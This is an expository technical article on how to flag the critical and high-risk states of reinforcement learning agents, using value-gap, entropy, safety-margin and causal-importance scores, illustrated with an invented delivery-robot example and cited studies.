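# Flagging the critical and high-risk states of a reinforcement learning agent from explanations of its decisions

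## What it means for a state to be critical or high-risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and Atari games, control robots and run communication networks. Most recent agents choose their actions with a deep neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for an action from the network's weights. One run may contain thousands of actions. At most steps the choice of action hardly matters, but at a few it determines whether the run succeeds or fails.

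Someone who has to check an agent before it is deployed, or find out why it failed, can look at only a small share of the moments at which it acts. A flag automatically marks a moment that deserves a look, a test or an intervention. We need to decide what flags should pick out before deciding how to compute them. There are at least two candidates, which are easy to confuse: moments when a lot depends on the agent's choice, and moments when failure is likely.

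### States, actions and values

At each time step the environment is in some state (for a robot: where it stands, how fast it is moving, what its sensors read) and the agent takes one of the actions open to it there. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Many tasks come in episodes, runs that stop at some final state, after which the agent starts afresh. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

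$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would have picked another action, and follows $\pi$ from the next step on. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains it as the benefit of picking $a$ once and then switching back to $\pi$. Many scores for decisions use $Q$ because it gives the expected return when only a single action is changed.

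The theory assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. Without this property, scoring individual states would make little sense, and one would have to score whole histories instead. Real agents often see only part of the state, so two moments that look identical to the agent can have quite different prospects.

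*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) designates a set of error states, which are final states the agent should not enter. It defines the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that a run starting in that state and following that policy ends in an error state. The paper keeps risk separate from the return, which in its example of a chemical plant is the plant's yield. If an explosion were instead counted in the return as a very large negative reward, a good policy would steer away from explosions, but nobody would know how probable one still was. Risk also differs from the variance of the return, which is what much of the older literature on "risk-sensitive" learning means by the word. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that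 heads for the goal as fast as possible.

Risk can still be computed like any other value. If a run receives a penalty of 1 for ending in an error state and no penalty otherwise, the expected undiscounted total is the probability of failure. In an episodic task where every run ends either at the goal or in failure, and the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for reaching the goal, $V^\pi(s)$ is the probability of success and the risk is $1 - V^\pi(s)$. This identity no longer holds if runs can end in a third way. For example, a delivery robot might park in a corner until its battery is flat, without falling down the stairs or delivering anything.

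### A delivery robot in five states

An invented example shows how the quantities differ. A robot delivers parcels in a building, and each delivery succeeds or fails, so every value is a probability of success. The five states below come from different deliveries, and in each one the robot chooses between two actions. The figures are the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. They assume that the robot behaves the same way afterwards whichever action it takes now, so any gap between the two figures comes from this one action.

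The stakes of a state are the value of its best action minus the value of its worst. The risk under the policy is the probability that the robot fails if it keeps acting as it was trained to, which here is one minus the value of the action it takes.

| State | Robot's action | Other action | Stakes | Risk under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open floor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B, junction by stairs | left, 0.98 | right, 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
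| C, skidding | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| D, the same kind of junction, floor marking repainted | right, 0.20 | left, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| E, closing door | wait, 0.97 | go, 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Ranked by stakes, the order is B, D, E, C, A. Ranked by risk, it is C, D, E, B, A. Both rankings put the open floor (A) last, but B and C swap places. The junction by the stairs (B) ranks high in stakes because a lot depends on the robot's choice, but low in risk because the robot chooses well. The skid (C) ranks high in risk because the delivery is probably already lost, which is also why the robot's choice there hardly matters.

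A score based on the gap between action values can also diverge from danger in driving. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes a self-driving car that follows another at a proper distance, with cars to its left and right. The car is in no particular danger, but the score is high because holding its speed is far better than any alternative, most of which end in a collision. When a collision is imminent, the score is low because all the actions are about equally bad. Du and Driggs-Campbell also used such a score to guide a search program that controls the surrounding cars and tries to make the self-driving car crash. By a published set of driving-safety rules, the crashes it found contained only slightly more unsafe moments than those found with a simple measure of distance to the car ahead. This result is consistent with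 the example, but it is limited evidence because it comes from one driving agent on one simulated highway.

Which ranking is better depends on what it is used for. A fault in the policy would do the most harm in high-stakes states, so they are worth testing even if the agent has behaved perfectly so far. High-risk states are those where things are going wrong. Flagging the skid would be correct, but it would barely help someone hoping to save that delivery, who would have to look at what the robot did before it started to skid.

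Stakes also have the weakness that, unlike risk under the policy, they depend on which actions are counted. Suppose the actions counted on the open floor (state A) also included driving straight at a wall, with a success probability of 0.05. The stakes in A would rise from 0.01 to 0.94, exceeding those at the junction by the stairs. The robot's risk in A would stay at 0.01 because the robot does not drive at walls.

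### What researchers call critical

Much of the literature uses "critical" to mean roughly what stakes measure. Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from driving lessons, in which a teacher may warn a student about an obstacle without saying whether to brake or turn. They define a state's criticality as how much the choice of action there influences the return, and treat it as proportional to the variance of the action values across actions under the optimal policy. To speed up learning, they proposed that a human rate each state's criticality from 0 to 1. A later account of the same algorithm, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), keeps the idea but argues against including the optimal policy in the definition, because the people rating the states often don't know the optimal policy.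 *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) aimed to detect critical states without human help, on the premise that the choice of action dramatically changes the chance of success in a few states.

These spread measures always rank states the same way when there are only two actions, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose a state has ten actions, nine with value 0.98 and one with 0.10. Best minus worst is 0.88, but best minus average, the form that Du and Driggs-Campbell used, is only 0.088, because an agent acting at random would usually be fine. If instead one action has value 0.98 and nine have 0.10, best minus worst is still 0.88, while best minus average rises to 0.792. The variance is the same in both cases. A reviewer who worries about a rare slip needs a measure that reacts to a single bad action, such as best minus worst, while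 one who worries that the agent is lost and acting more or less at random will prefer best minus average.

Other work identifies critical states by the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, but papers disagree on whether low or high entropy is the sign. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) treats a state as critical when entropy is low. It also offers a definition based on action values, which proved more reliable in practice because a policy may learn to exploit quirks of the environment to keep its entropy high. *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents, treats a state as critical when entropy is high, on the grounds that people hesitate over decisions that matter. This criterion could flag the wrong state for the robot, which might well hesitate on the open floor, because 0.99 and 0.98 are nearly the same,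 yet may turn right at the repainted junction without hesitation.

A definition based on risk avoids some of these problems. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sort states into four categories as part of a system that explains which actions a safety filter blocks. The risk of a state is the lowest probability, over all policies, of violating a safety requirement within a given number of steps. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The user sets a threshold $\epsilon$ for acceptable risk.

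- In a safe state, every action has a risk of at most $\epsilon$.
- In a critical state, at least one action has a risk of at most $\epsilon$ and at least one has more.
- In a dangerous state, every action has a risk above $\epsilon$, though no violation has happened yet.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

For the robot, assume that the way it acts after each of the five moments is also the safest available, so that the risk of an action is one minus its success probability, and assume a threshold of 0.1. The open floor is safe, with risks of 0.01 and 0.02. The skid is dangerous, with risks of 0.85 and 0.88. The two junctions and the closing door are critical, with risks of 0.02 and 0.90 in B, 0.05 and 0.80 in D, and 0.03 and 0.70 in E. None of the five states is unsafe, but a state with the robot at the bottom of the stairs would be.

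D is critical because a safe action is available there, even though the robot fails four times out of five, almost as often as in the skid. The categories don't depend on what this particular robot tends to do. Its failures in D are due to its policy, whereas in C no policy could do much better. The category alone therefore doesn't distinguish D from B and E, where the robot acts well. Telling them apart also requires the risk under the policy.

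A state's category also depends on the threshold, which reflects someone's tolerance for failure. With the same building and robot, lowering the threshold to 0.04 would make the repainted junction dangerous, since even a left turn carries a risk of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.01 would make the open floor critical.

### Why the robot turns right

None of these numbers shows what the robot bases its decisions on. In B and D it steers by the floor marking, and in E by the door sensor. During training the marking always led away from the stairs, so following it worked. Somebody has since repainted the marking at the junction in D so that it leads right, and the robot follows it. Stakes and risk show that D goes badly, but they would be the same if a faulty motor had made the robot turn right. They also make the robot look sound in B, although it relies there on the same marking that leads it wrong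 in D.

Finding the reason requires another kind of explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes, among other categories, feature-level methods, which look for the parts of the agent's observation that mattered most to its action, from state-level methods, which look for the steps of a run that mattered most to its result. Applied to D, a feature-level method gives separate scores to the floor marking, the door sensor, the speed and the other features. A state-level method gives D a single score that can be compared with those of other states. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because both are called "importance". Feature scores do not rank states, because the floor marking would score high in B as well as in D, even though nothing is wrong in B. A state score does not show why the agent chose its action.

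The correlations in the training runs do not show why the robot turned left. It turned left at junctions where the painted marking led left, and at those same junctions the stairs were on the right. The records fit a robot that follows paint and a robot that avoids stairs equally well. Telling them apart requires changing the paint while leaving the stairs where they are, and causal models define such changes precisely.

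A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and on the knob setting, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is any meat on the grill. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, so it affects only what lies downstream. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high. Merely observing a low flame is also evidence about what lies upstream, because somebody has probably turned the knob down.

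Stakes are already causal in this sense, because they compare the outcome of setting the robot's action to left with the outcome of setting it to right. Answering the question about the paint requires intervening earlier in the causal chain, on a feature of the state, and allowing the action to change in response.

Often the question is about one recorded event, such as whether the robot would have turned left on that occasion if the marking had led left. This is a counterfactual question, and *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives three steps for answering it. The first step, abduction, infers the hidden background conditions from what actually happened. The second, action, replaces the equation of the variable one wants to change. The third, prediction, recomputes the outcome from the altered model with the same background conditions.

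In a made-up numerical example of these steps for the robot, the marking signal is +1 when the marking leads right and −1 when it leads left. The robot's turn, in degrees to the right, is 30 times the signal plus a disturbance $u$ that covers everything else affecting the turn, such as worn wheels and sensor noise. On the recorded occasion, the signal was +1 and the robot turned 34 degrees.

1. Abduction: $34 = 30 \times 1 + u$, so $u = 4$.
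2. Action: set the signal to −1, and leave the stairs and everything else alone.
3. Prediction: $30 \times (-1) + 4 = -26$, a left turn of 26 degrees.

If the marking had been different, the robot would have turned left. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses this procedure to explain an action with a causal importance vector, which has one number per feature for how far the action would move if that feature were different. In the paper's example of an agent that waters crops, the numbers for humidity, crop weight and radiation might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

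The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including how the hidden noise enters. Suppose the disturbance multiplies the turn instead of adding to it. The recorded 34 degrees then gives a factor of 34/30, and the counterfactual turn is 34 degrees to the left, not 26. Both models fit the recorded turn, so that turn alone cannot show which is right. Here they agree on the direction, which is all a reviewer needs, but such agreement is not guaranteed. Pearl notes that in medicine nobody can both treat a patient and leave him untreated, so no experiment can test some counterfactuals about individuals. With an agent in a simulator, however, one can repaint the marking and run the moment again, provided the simulator can restore a saved state and reuse the same random numbers.

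A feature can get a large number for a good reason, so the number alone doesn't indicate a problem. The door sensor in E would get one too, because it detects the condition that makes waiting the correct action. The floor marking is a misleading feature, meaning that it appeared alongside the correct action in training but didn't make that action correct. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the task as well as the robot.

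### From a score to a flag

To turn a score into a flag, one picks a cut-off and marks every state above it. The cut-off usually follows from the alarm budget, the share of states that reviewers can afford to have flagged. Two proportions then describe how well the flag does against a list of states that it ought to have caught:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged states that are on the list}}{\text{all flagged states}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{flagged states that are on the list}}{\text{all states on the list}}$$

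Low precision wastes the reviewers' time, and low recall lets failures through. Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision. Accuracy, the share of states that the flag classifies correctly, is nearly useless here because the states that matter are so rare. If 10 states out of 10,000 belong on the list, a flag that never goes off is right 99.9% of the time. If reviewers look at 1% of the states, or 100, and find 8 of the 10, recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.08. The highest possible precision with 100 flags and 10 targets is 0.10.

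The choice of states for the list matters at least as much as the choice of score. Suppose the budget allows flagging two of the robot's five states. Stakes flag B and D, while risk under the policy flags C and D. If the list holds the states in which the robot took a bad action and had a good one available, it contains only D, and both scores have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. If it holds all the critical states (B, D and E), stakes have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, while risk has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. If it holds the states from which the robot will probably fail (C and D), stakes have a precision and recall of 1/2, while risk has a precision and recall of 1.

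That perfect result doesn't show that the flag works, because the same number produced both the list and the flag. Testing the flag requires failures identified without it, whether by recording them as they happen, planting them deliberately or proving formally that they occur.

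## Flags from the agent's own value estimates

Many trained agents come with estimates of the action values that define stakes. Q-learning fits a function that predicts the return of every action in a state, and many actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to do this alongside the policy. Flags based on these estimates are the oldest kind, and they require the least computation because subtracting one predicted value from another gives an estimate of the stakes without further runs in the environment.

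### The formulas

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had one trained agent teach another. The teacher watched a student play and could suggest only a fixed number of actions, so it had to save its suggestions for moments that mattered. It gave advice when the following score, computed from its own learned action values, reached a threshold:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

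This number, here called the Q-gap, is the formula for stakes with estimates in place of the true values. An earlier thesis had computed it from a learner's unfinished estimates and treated it as a sign of the learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor thought it was a better guide to importance when computed from the estimates of a teacher that had finished learning. In Pac-Man, their teachers could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Students learned slightly but consistently faster when the teacher gave advice only in high-gap states than when it gave it all at the start, at least when teacher and student used the same algorithm and features.

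Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the Q-gap to choose video clips that introduce an agent to people. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* gives two other rules. One puts a cut-off $t$ on best minus average:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s) > t$$

where $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the mean of the estimates for all actions in the state. The other is the low-entropy rule, which needs only the policy's action probabilities:

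$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s) < t$$

The entropy rule suits agents trained to maximize return plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus encourages such an agent to randomize wherever doing so barely reduces return, so it should act predictably only where the choice of action matters. An agent trained on return alone may act predictably everywhere, and the rule would then flag every state.

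*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* starts from the uncertainty in the return. Some of it is due to the choice of action and some to luck afterwards. If the action is drawn uniformly at random, the part due to the choice is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[R \mid s,a]\big] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

A state where chance alone decides the outcome scores zero, however much the returns vary, because no action changes the odds. With two actions, the variance of their Q-values is the squared gap between them divided by four.

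### Thresholds, scale and continuous actions

A Q-gap is measured in units of reward, so a cut-off that works for one agent may be useless for another. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher, spread evenly over that teacher's range of scores. In Pac-Man, the best thresholds ranged from 20 to 250, depending on the teacher and student. They could find these only by seeing how well the students did.

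Discounting also shrinks some Q-gaps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mistake that loses one point 200 steps later lowers the discounted return by only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. A flag based on the Q-gap will therefore tend to pick out decisions whose consequences arrive quickly.

Ranking the states avoids the problem of units. The variance paper flags the top 10% of states, or the top 10% of those recently visited when there are too many to score. This works well when the number of alarms is limited, but a percentage cut-off always flags some states, even in a building without stairs or doors, where no choice matters.

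Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cannot all be listed. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* divided the steering range into 200 equal steps, and the variance paper drew 1,000 random actions per state. Both methods give weight to actions the agent would never take. This affects the Q-gap most, because it depends on the lowest estimate, which often belongs to an action the agent has rarely tried and the critic has little data about. Some critics estimate only the value of a state, $V(s)$. Computing any of these gaps with such a critic requires simulating one step for each action and scoring the resulting state.

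### What people learn from the flagged states

Amir and Amir tested their high-gap clips on three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored on average 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Each summary had five clips of 40 steps. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with high-gap clips as with the first clips the agent produced, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when participants compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. In that comparison, participants chose better with high-gap clips than with random clips but were no more confident.

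When a flag has a budget, the highest-scoring states may all be versions of one situation. To avoid this, Amir and Amir also tried a variant that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever has the larger gap. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the variant raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 over the basic method in the hardest comparison, between the two weakest agents. People often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which the 200-episode agent was caught by a ghost.

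The trust paper examined how people react when the flagged states reveal a problem. In its first study, 72 people in six groups judged policies for Pong. One group saw only a win rate, and the others saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, most with one deliberate error. Showing a wrong action in a critical state sharply lowered trust. Leaving out a critical state, which people notice far less readily than a wrong action, did not lower their ratings. Participants who saw these incomplete sets tended to take control somewhat more often, but the effect was weak and not statistically significant.

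The second study used two real driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 steps, but the less-trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw ten critical states, a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states from both policies. Only those who saw critical states took control from the less-trained policy significantly more often than from the other. They also rated the less-trained policy as less trustworthy, but this difference was not significant.

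These studies show that high-scoring states help people compare agents. A flag has to catch an agent's bad decisions, and the studies do not measure how many of those the score catches.

### Learning speed and forced deviations

The variance paper evaluated its score by using it to speed up training. In flagged states, the agent usually took the action it currently rated best, and it explored more freely elsewhere. In a maze of 121 cells with a single gap between two cliffs, the score was highest in the gap, as it should be. The median number of steps to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450 over 100 runs with each method. Agents trained with the score also earned higher returns over the last 97.5% of training in the Atari game Breakout and the last 63% in a simulated walking task, with 25 runs per method. In Breakout, the score was high when the paddle had to move toward the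 ball and low once the paddle was certain to reach it.

Faster learning suggests that the scores contain useful information, but an agent can learn faster even if its flags miss many of the states that matter. The scores also changed during training. In some of the walking agents, performance rose soon after the critic's highest-scoring states became close to its final top ten. Earlier in training, the same formula had given other states the highest scores.

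Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole runs instead of single states. They multiply the Q-gap by a second term and average the product over the run:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Delta Q(s)\,R(s,a)$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $|\tau|$ its number of steps and $\Delta Q(s)$ the Q-gap. The best-performing second term was $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, which measures how close the agent is to its goal. The ranked runs were collected throughout training, so they included both good and bad ones. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs earned 207 points on average, against 117 with the Q-gap alone. In Acrobot, a swinging task, the difference was small, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

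They then took the best of the highest-ranked runs, went back to each of its states, forbade the original action and let the agent continue from there. With the combined score, every deviation in Acrobot took longer than the original run, and the deviations in LunarLander earned less reward. With the Q-gap alone, some deviations did better than the original. Clifford and colleagues count this against the Q-gap, since they wanted to find runs worth imitating. For someone looking for faults, this result is more interesting, because when a deviation does better, the original action may have been a mistake.

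The method branches at every state of the run, although the abstract describes these deviations as starting from critical states. The paper leaves restricting them to a few critical states for future work. The goal term would also be a poor addition to a flag, because it lowers the score wherever the agent's prospects are bad, including many states a reviewer would want to see.

### When the agent misjudges its own stakes

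All of these scores depend on the agent correctly estimating how much its choices matter. Suppose the delivery robot's estimates are accurate except at the repainted junction (D), where it estimates a success probability of 0.60 for left and 0.65 for right. The true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.20. The robot therefore turns right, and its Q-gap there is 0.05 instead of 0.75.

To compute entropies as well, we assume that the robot trained with an entropy bonus, so that the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q/0.1}$. We also assume that after training it always takes the more probable action.

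| State | True stakes | Robot's Q-gap | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open floor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.998 |
| B, junction by stairs | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| C, skidding | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.984 |
| D, repainted junction | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.956 |
| E, closing door | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.014 |

With a budget of two flags, the Q-gap now marks B and E, where the robot acts well. It misses D, the only state where the robot takes a bad action while a good one is available, so precision and recall for such states are both zero. With the true stakes, precision was 1/2 and recall was 1. Switching to variance or to best minus average doesn't help, because the variance in D is 225 times too small and best minus average is half the Q-gap when there are two actions.

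This result is only partly due to the choice of numbers. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate makes a mistake only if the error in its estimates is larger than the true gap between the actions. If large errors are rarer than small ones, most of the errors that cause mistakes will be only just large enough to do so. They leave the two estimates nearly tied, so the Q-gap score tends to be low when the agent has made a mistake. For example, suppose the true gap between two actions is 0.3, and the error in the estimated difference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent then picks the worse action about 7% of the time, and in two thirds of those cases its Q-gap is below 0.1.

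An agent can also be confidently wrong. If the robot had estimated 0.10 for left and 0.95 for right, the Q-gap in D would have been 0.85, enough to trigger the flag. The score depends only on the size of the gap, so it can catch a mistake when the agent is confident but not when its estimates are nearly tied.

Measurements on a language-model agent are consistent with this. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested a critic in a text game of household tasks. At randomly chosen states, they tried the different actions the agent had proposed and ran the agent to the end three times after each one. In 195 pairs of actions with different success rates, the critic had ranked the better action higher in only 57%. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps in success rate and 71% in the quarter with the largest.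 The true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because success rates based on three runs are noisy. Although the critic's values were evidently a poor guide to most individual choices, they still improved the agent on average. Letting the critic choose among four proposed actions, given the real next state for each, raised the success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% with a majority vote.

Entropy has the same problem whether low or high values are flagged. At a budget of two, low entropy marks B and E, high entropy marks A and C, and neither finds D. High entropy can mean that the actions are equally good, as on the open floor, or that the agent can't tell which is better, as at the repainted junction. The entropy values, 0.998 and 0.956, don't distinguish these cases. This may be why researchers interpret entropy in opposite ways. *CARL* found higher entropy in the high-criticality states of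 a language-model search agent, whose training doesn't necessarily link randomness to low stakes.

The robot estimates its chance of success in D at 0.65, well below its estimates of 0.97 or more in A, B and E, so flagging the two states with the lowest estimated value marks C and D. But this works only because the robot is mistaken about D without also being optimistic about it. If its estimates in D were 0.93 for left and 0.98 for right, this method would fail too.

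### Checking the estimates against something else

One response is to keep the easily computed score but measure how it relates to lost return. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) object that earlier tests mostly penalized false alarms and ignored critical states with low scores. They define the "true criticality" of a moment as the expected loss of return when random actions replace the agent's own for $n$ steps, and estimate it by running the simulator repeatedly from that moment. They then relate these losses to a score based on the difference between the best and worst actions. This gives them a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can probably take before the loss exceeds a limit set by the user. The score's units are arbitrary, but a supervisor can understand a margin measured in actions.

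For one agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, about nine times as many as a random 5% would contain. This is good evidence that a score that takes little compute can direct attention to dangerous periods. It doesn't show that a supervisor could have prevented those losses, since some may have been unavoidable by then. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter account of the method, also reports that there is often considerable noise in the relationship between the score and the measured loss.

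Even perfect measurements of this kind need careful reading, because they compare random actions with whatever the agent does. At junction B, one random action lowers the robot's chance of success from 0.98 to an average of 0.54, a loss of 0.44. At D, it raises the chance from 0.20 to an average of 0.575, a loss of −0.375. D comes last when the junctions are sorted from largest loss to smallest, but its strongly negative loss is the clearest warning in the table, since it means that the robot does worse than chance. Strongly negative losses should therefore be flagged.

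Another reply is to use a different critic. Amir and Amir recognized that a weak agent may not give high scores to the states people find important, and suggested aggregating the scores of several agents, but they did not test this. The method of aggregation affects the result. If a second critic has the correct values for all five states, averaging the two critics' estimates in D gives 0.775 for left and 0.425 for right. The gap is 0.35, which still ranks D third, behind B and E. Taking the larger of the two critics' gaps gives 0.75 and puts D second. A better method is to use the second critic's values to calculate how much worse the robot's chosen action is than the best one, which gives 0.75 in D and zero in every other state.

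Torrey and Taylor tested something close to that last score. In their mistake correcting method, the student announced its action in advance, and the teacher intervened only if the state had a large enough Q-gap and the teacher would have acted differently. In Pac-Man this worked better than the Q-gap alone. It helped even when the teacher's features limited its score to about 2,600 points a game and the student could reach 3,800, so a second critic can be useful even if it belongs to a worse agent. But these students were still learning and made many mistakes. A reviewer of a finished agent is looking for rare mistakes, and many disagreements with a weaker critic would be errors by the critic.

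*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the value estimates of agents that work together. Its "Q-value gap" is the difference between two agents' highest action values in the same state, not a difference between actions. A state becomes a test case if the gap exceeds a threshold found by experiment. In two examples from the Simple Spread task, gaps of 4.5 and 9.57 exceeded thresholds of 3.79 and 6.79, and the testers used the mismatch to explain the failures that followed. These examples make it plausible that disagreement is a warning sign, but they don't show how many failures it would miss.

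The robot's case also suggests a limit of ensembles, which are sets of critics trained separately and then compared. Different starting weights can produce different random errors, which would show up as disagreement between the critics. But if every critic learns from deliveries in which the floor marking led away from the stairs, they may all make the same mistake about the repainted junction, and comparing them would not reveal it. At least one critic would need experience of junctions where the marking and the safe direction differ.

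The same gap in experience affects which states get a score at all. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent that always starts in one room may never enter another during training, so clips from its training runs can't show what it would do there. They used a second policy to steer the agent into a wide range of reachable states before letting it act on its own. They then gave people two tests of how well they understood the agent's behavior from new starting positions. On one of the tests, people who had watched the resulting videos did better than those who had watched low-entropy or random states. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be to send it past repainted junctions before computing any scores.

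## Causal explanations of single actions, and a check for misleading features

Stakes and value estimates don't show which features of the state an agent bases its choice on. To find a weakness such as the delivery robot's reliance on the floor marking before it causes a failure, one has to change the features and see whether the agent's action changes. Wang and colleagues use a causal model fitted to recorded runs to calculate the results of such changes.

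### From recorded runs to an importance vector

The method starts from a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Features can affect each other within a time step, as humidity affects crop weight, and they can affect features at the next step through the environment's dynamics. The user must supply these arrows, either from knowledge of the task or with an algorithm that infers causal structure from data. Wang and colleagues also draw an arrow from every state feature to the action, since the policy could use any of them.

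The graph does not show how strong the effects are. To estimate this, they fit a function for each variable by ordinary supervised learning on runs of the trained agent:

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i) + U_i$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ stands for the variables with arrows into $V_i$, and $U_i$ for everything else that affects $V_i$, such as random noise or hidden features. The function can take any form, but $U_i$ must be added to its output, so $U_i$ in each recorded case is the recorded value of $V_i$ minus the predicted one.

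As in the example of the repainted marking, the method keeps this noise fixed, changes feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ and recomputes everything downstream, including the action, which becomes $a'_i$. The importance of the feature is the change in the action per unit of change in the feature:

$$w^{(i)} = \frac{|a'_i - a|}{|\delta|}$$

Wang and colleagues calculate this for a positive and a negative $\delta$ and average the two results. In the robot's numerical example, the importance of the marking for the recorded turn is $|-26-34|/2 = 30$ degrees per unit of signal.

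If the agent has only a few possible actions, a small change in a feature often leaves the action as it was. The score is then zero, just as it would be if the policy ignored the feature altogether. For such cases there is a second score, based on the action value:

$$w_Q^{(i)} = \frac{|Q^\pi(s'_i, a'_i) - Q^\pi(s,a)|}{|\delta|}$$

where $s'_i$ is the whole state after the change has spread to the other features. This score can be misleading in its own way. Wang and colleagues give an example with two features and a reward of $100\,S_2 + a\,S_1$, where the action $a$ lies between −1 and 1. The best policy chooses 1 or −1 depending on the sign of $S_1$ and takes no notice of $S_2$. But the Q-based importance is 100 for $S_2$ and, away from the point where $S_1$ changes sign, only 1 for $S_1$. A feature can matter a great deal to the agent's prospects without affecting what it does, so they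 recommend the action-based score by default and the Q-based one as a supplement.

The method measures the influence of earlier steps by chaining copies of the graph, one per time step. A change to yesterday's humidity then affects today's irrigation through yesterday's irrigation and today's crop weight. All the copies use the same functions, so the method works only if the causal relations stay the same over time.

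### Direct effects, indirect effects and saliency maps

The usual alternative is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input, often the pixels of an image, that most affect the agent's action. A typical method changes one part at a time and keeps the rest fixed, so it measures only each part's direct effect on the action.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single decision. With the numbers from their appendix, the equations are

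$$S_2 = 2S_1 + U_2, \qquad S_3 = -V + U_3, \qquad A = S_1 - 2S_2^2 + 3S_3 + U_A$$

where $V$ is a variable that the policy does not receive as input. On the occasion in question, $S_1 = 0.50$ and $S_2 = 0.86$. If $S_1$ rises slightly and everything else stays fixed, the action rises by the same amount, so a saliency map gives $S_1$ an importance of 1. But raising $S_1$ also raises $S_2$, which lowers the action. The total effect per unit of change is $1 - 4 \times 0.86 \times 2 = -5.88$, giving an importance of 5.88. Both methods give 3.44 for $S_2$ and 3 for $S_3$, so $S_1$ comes last with the saliency map and first with the causal score. The causal method also gives $V$ a score of 3, whereas the saliency map has no score for it.

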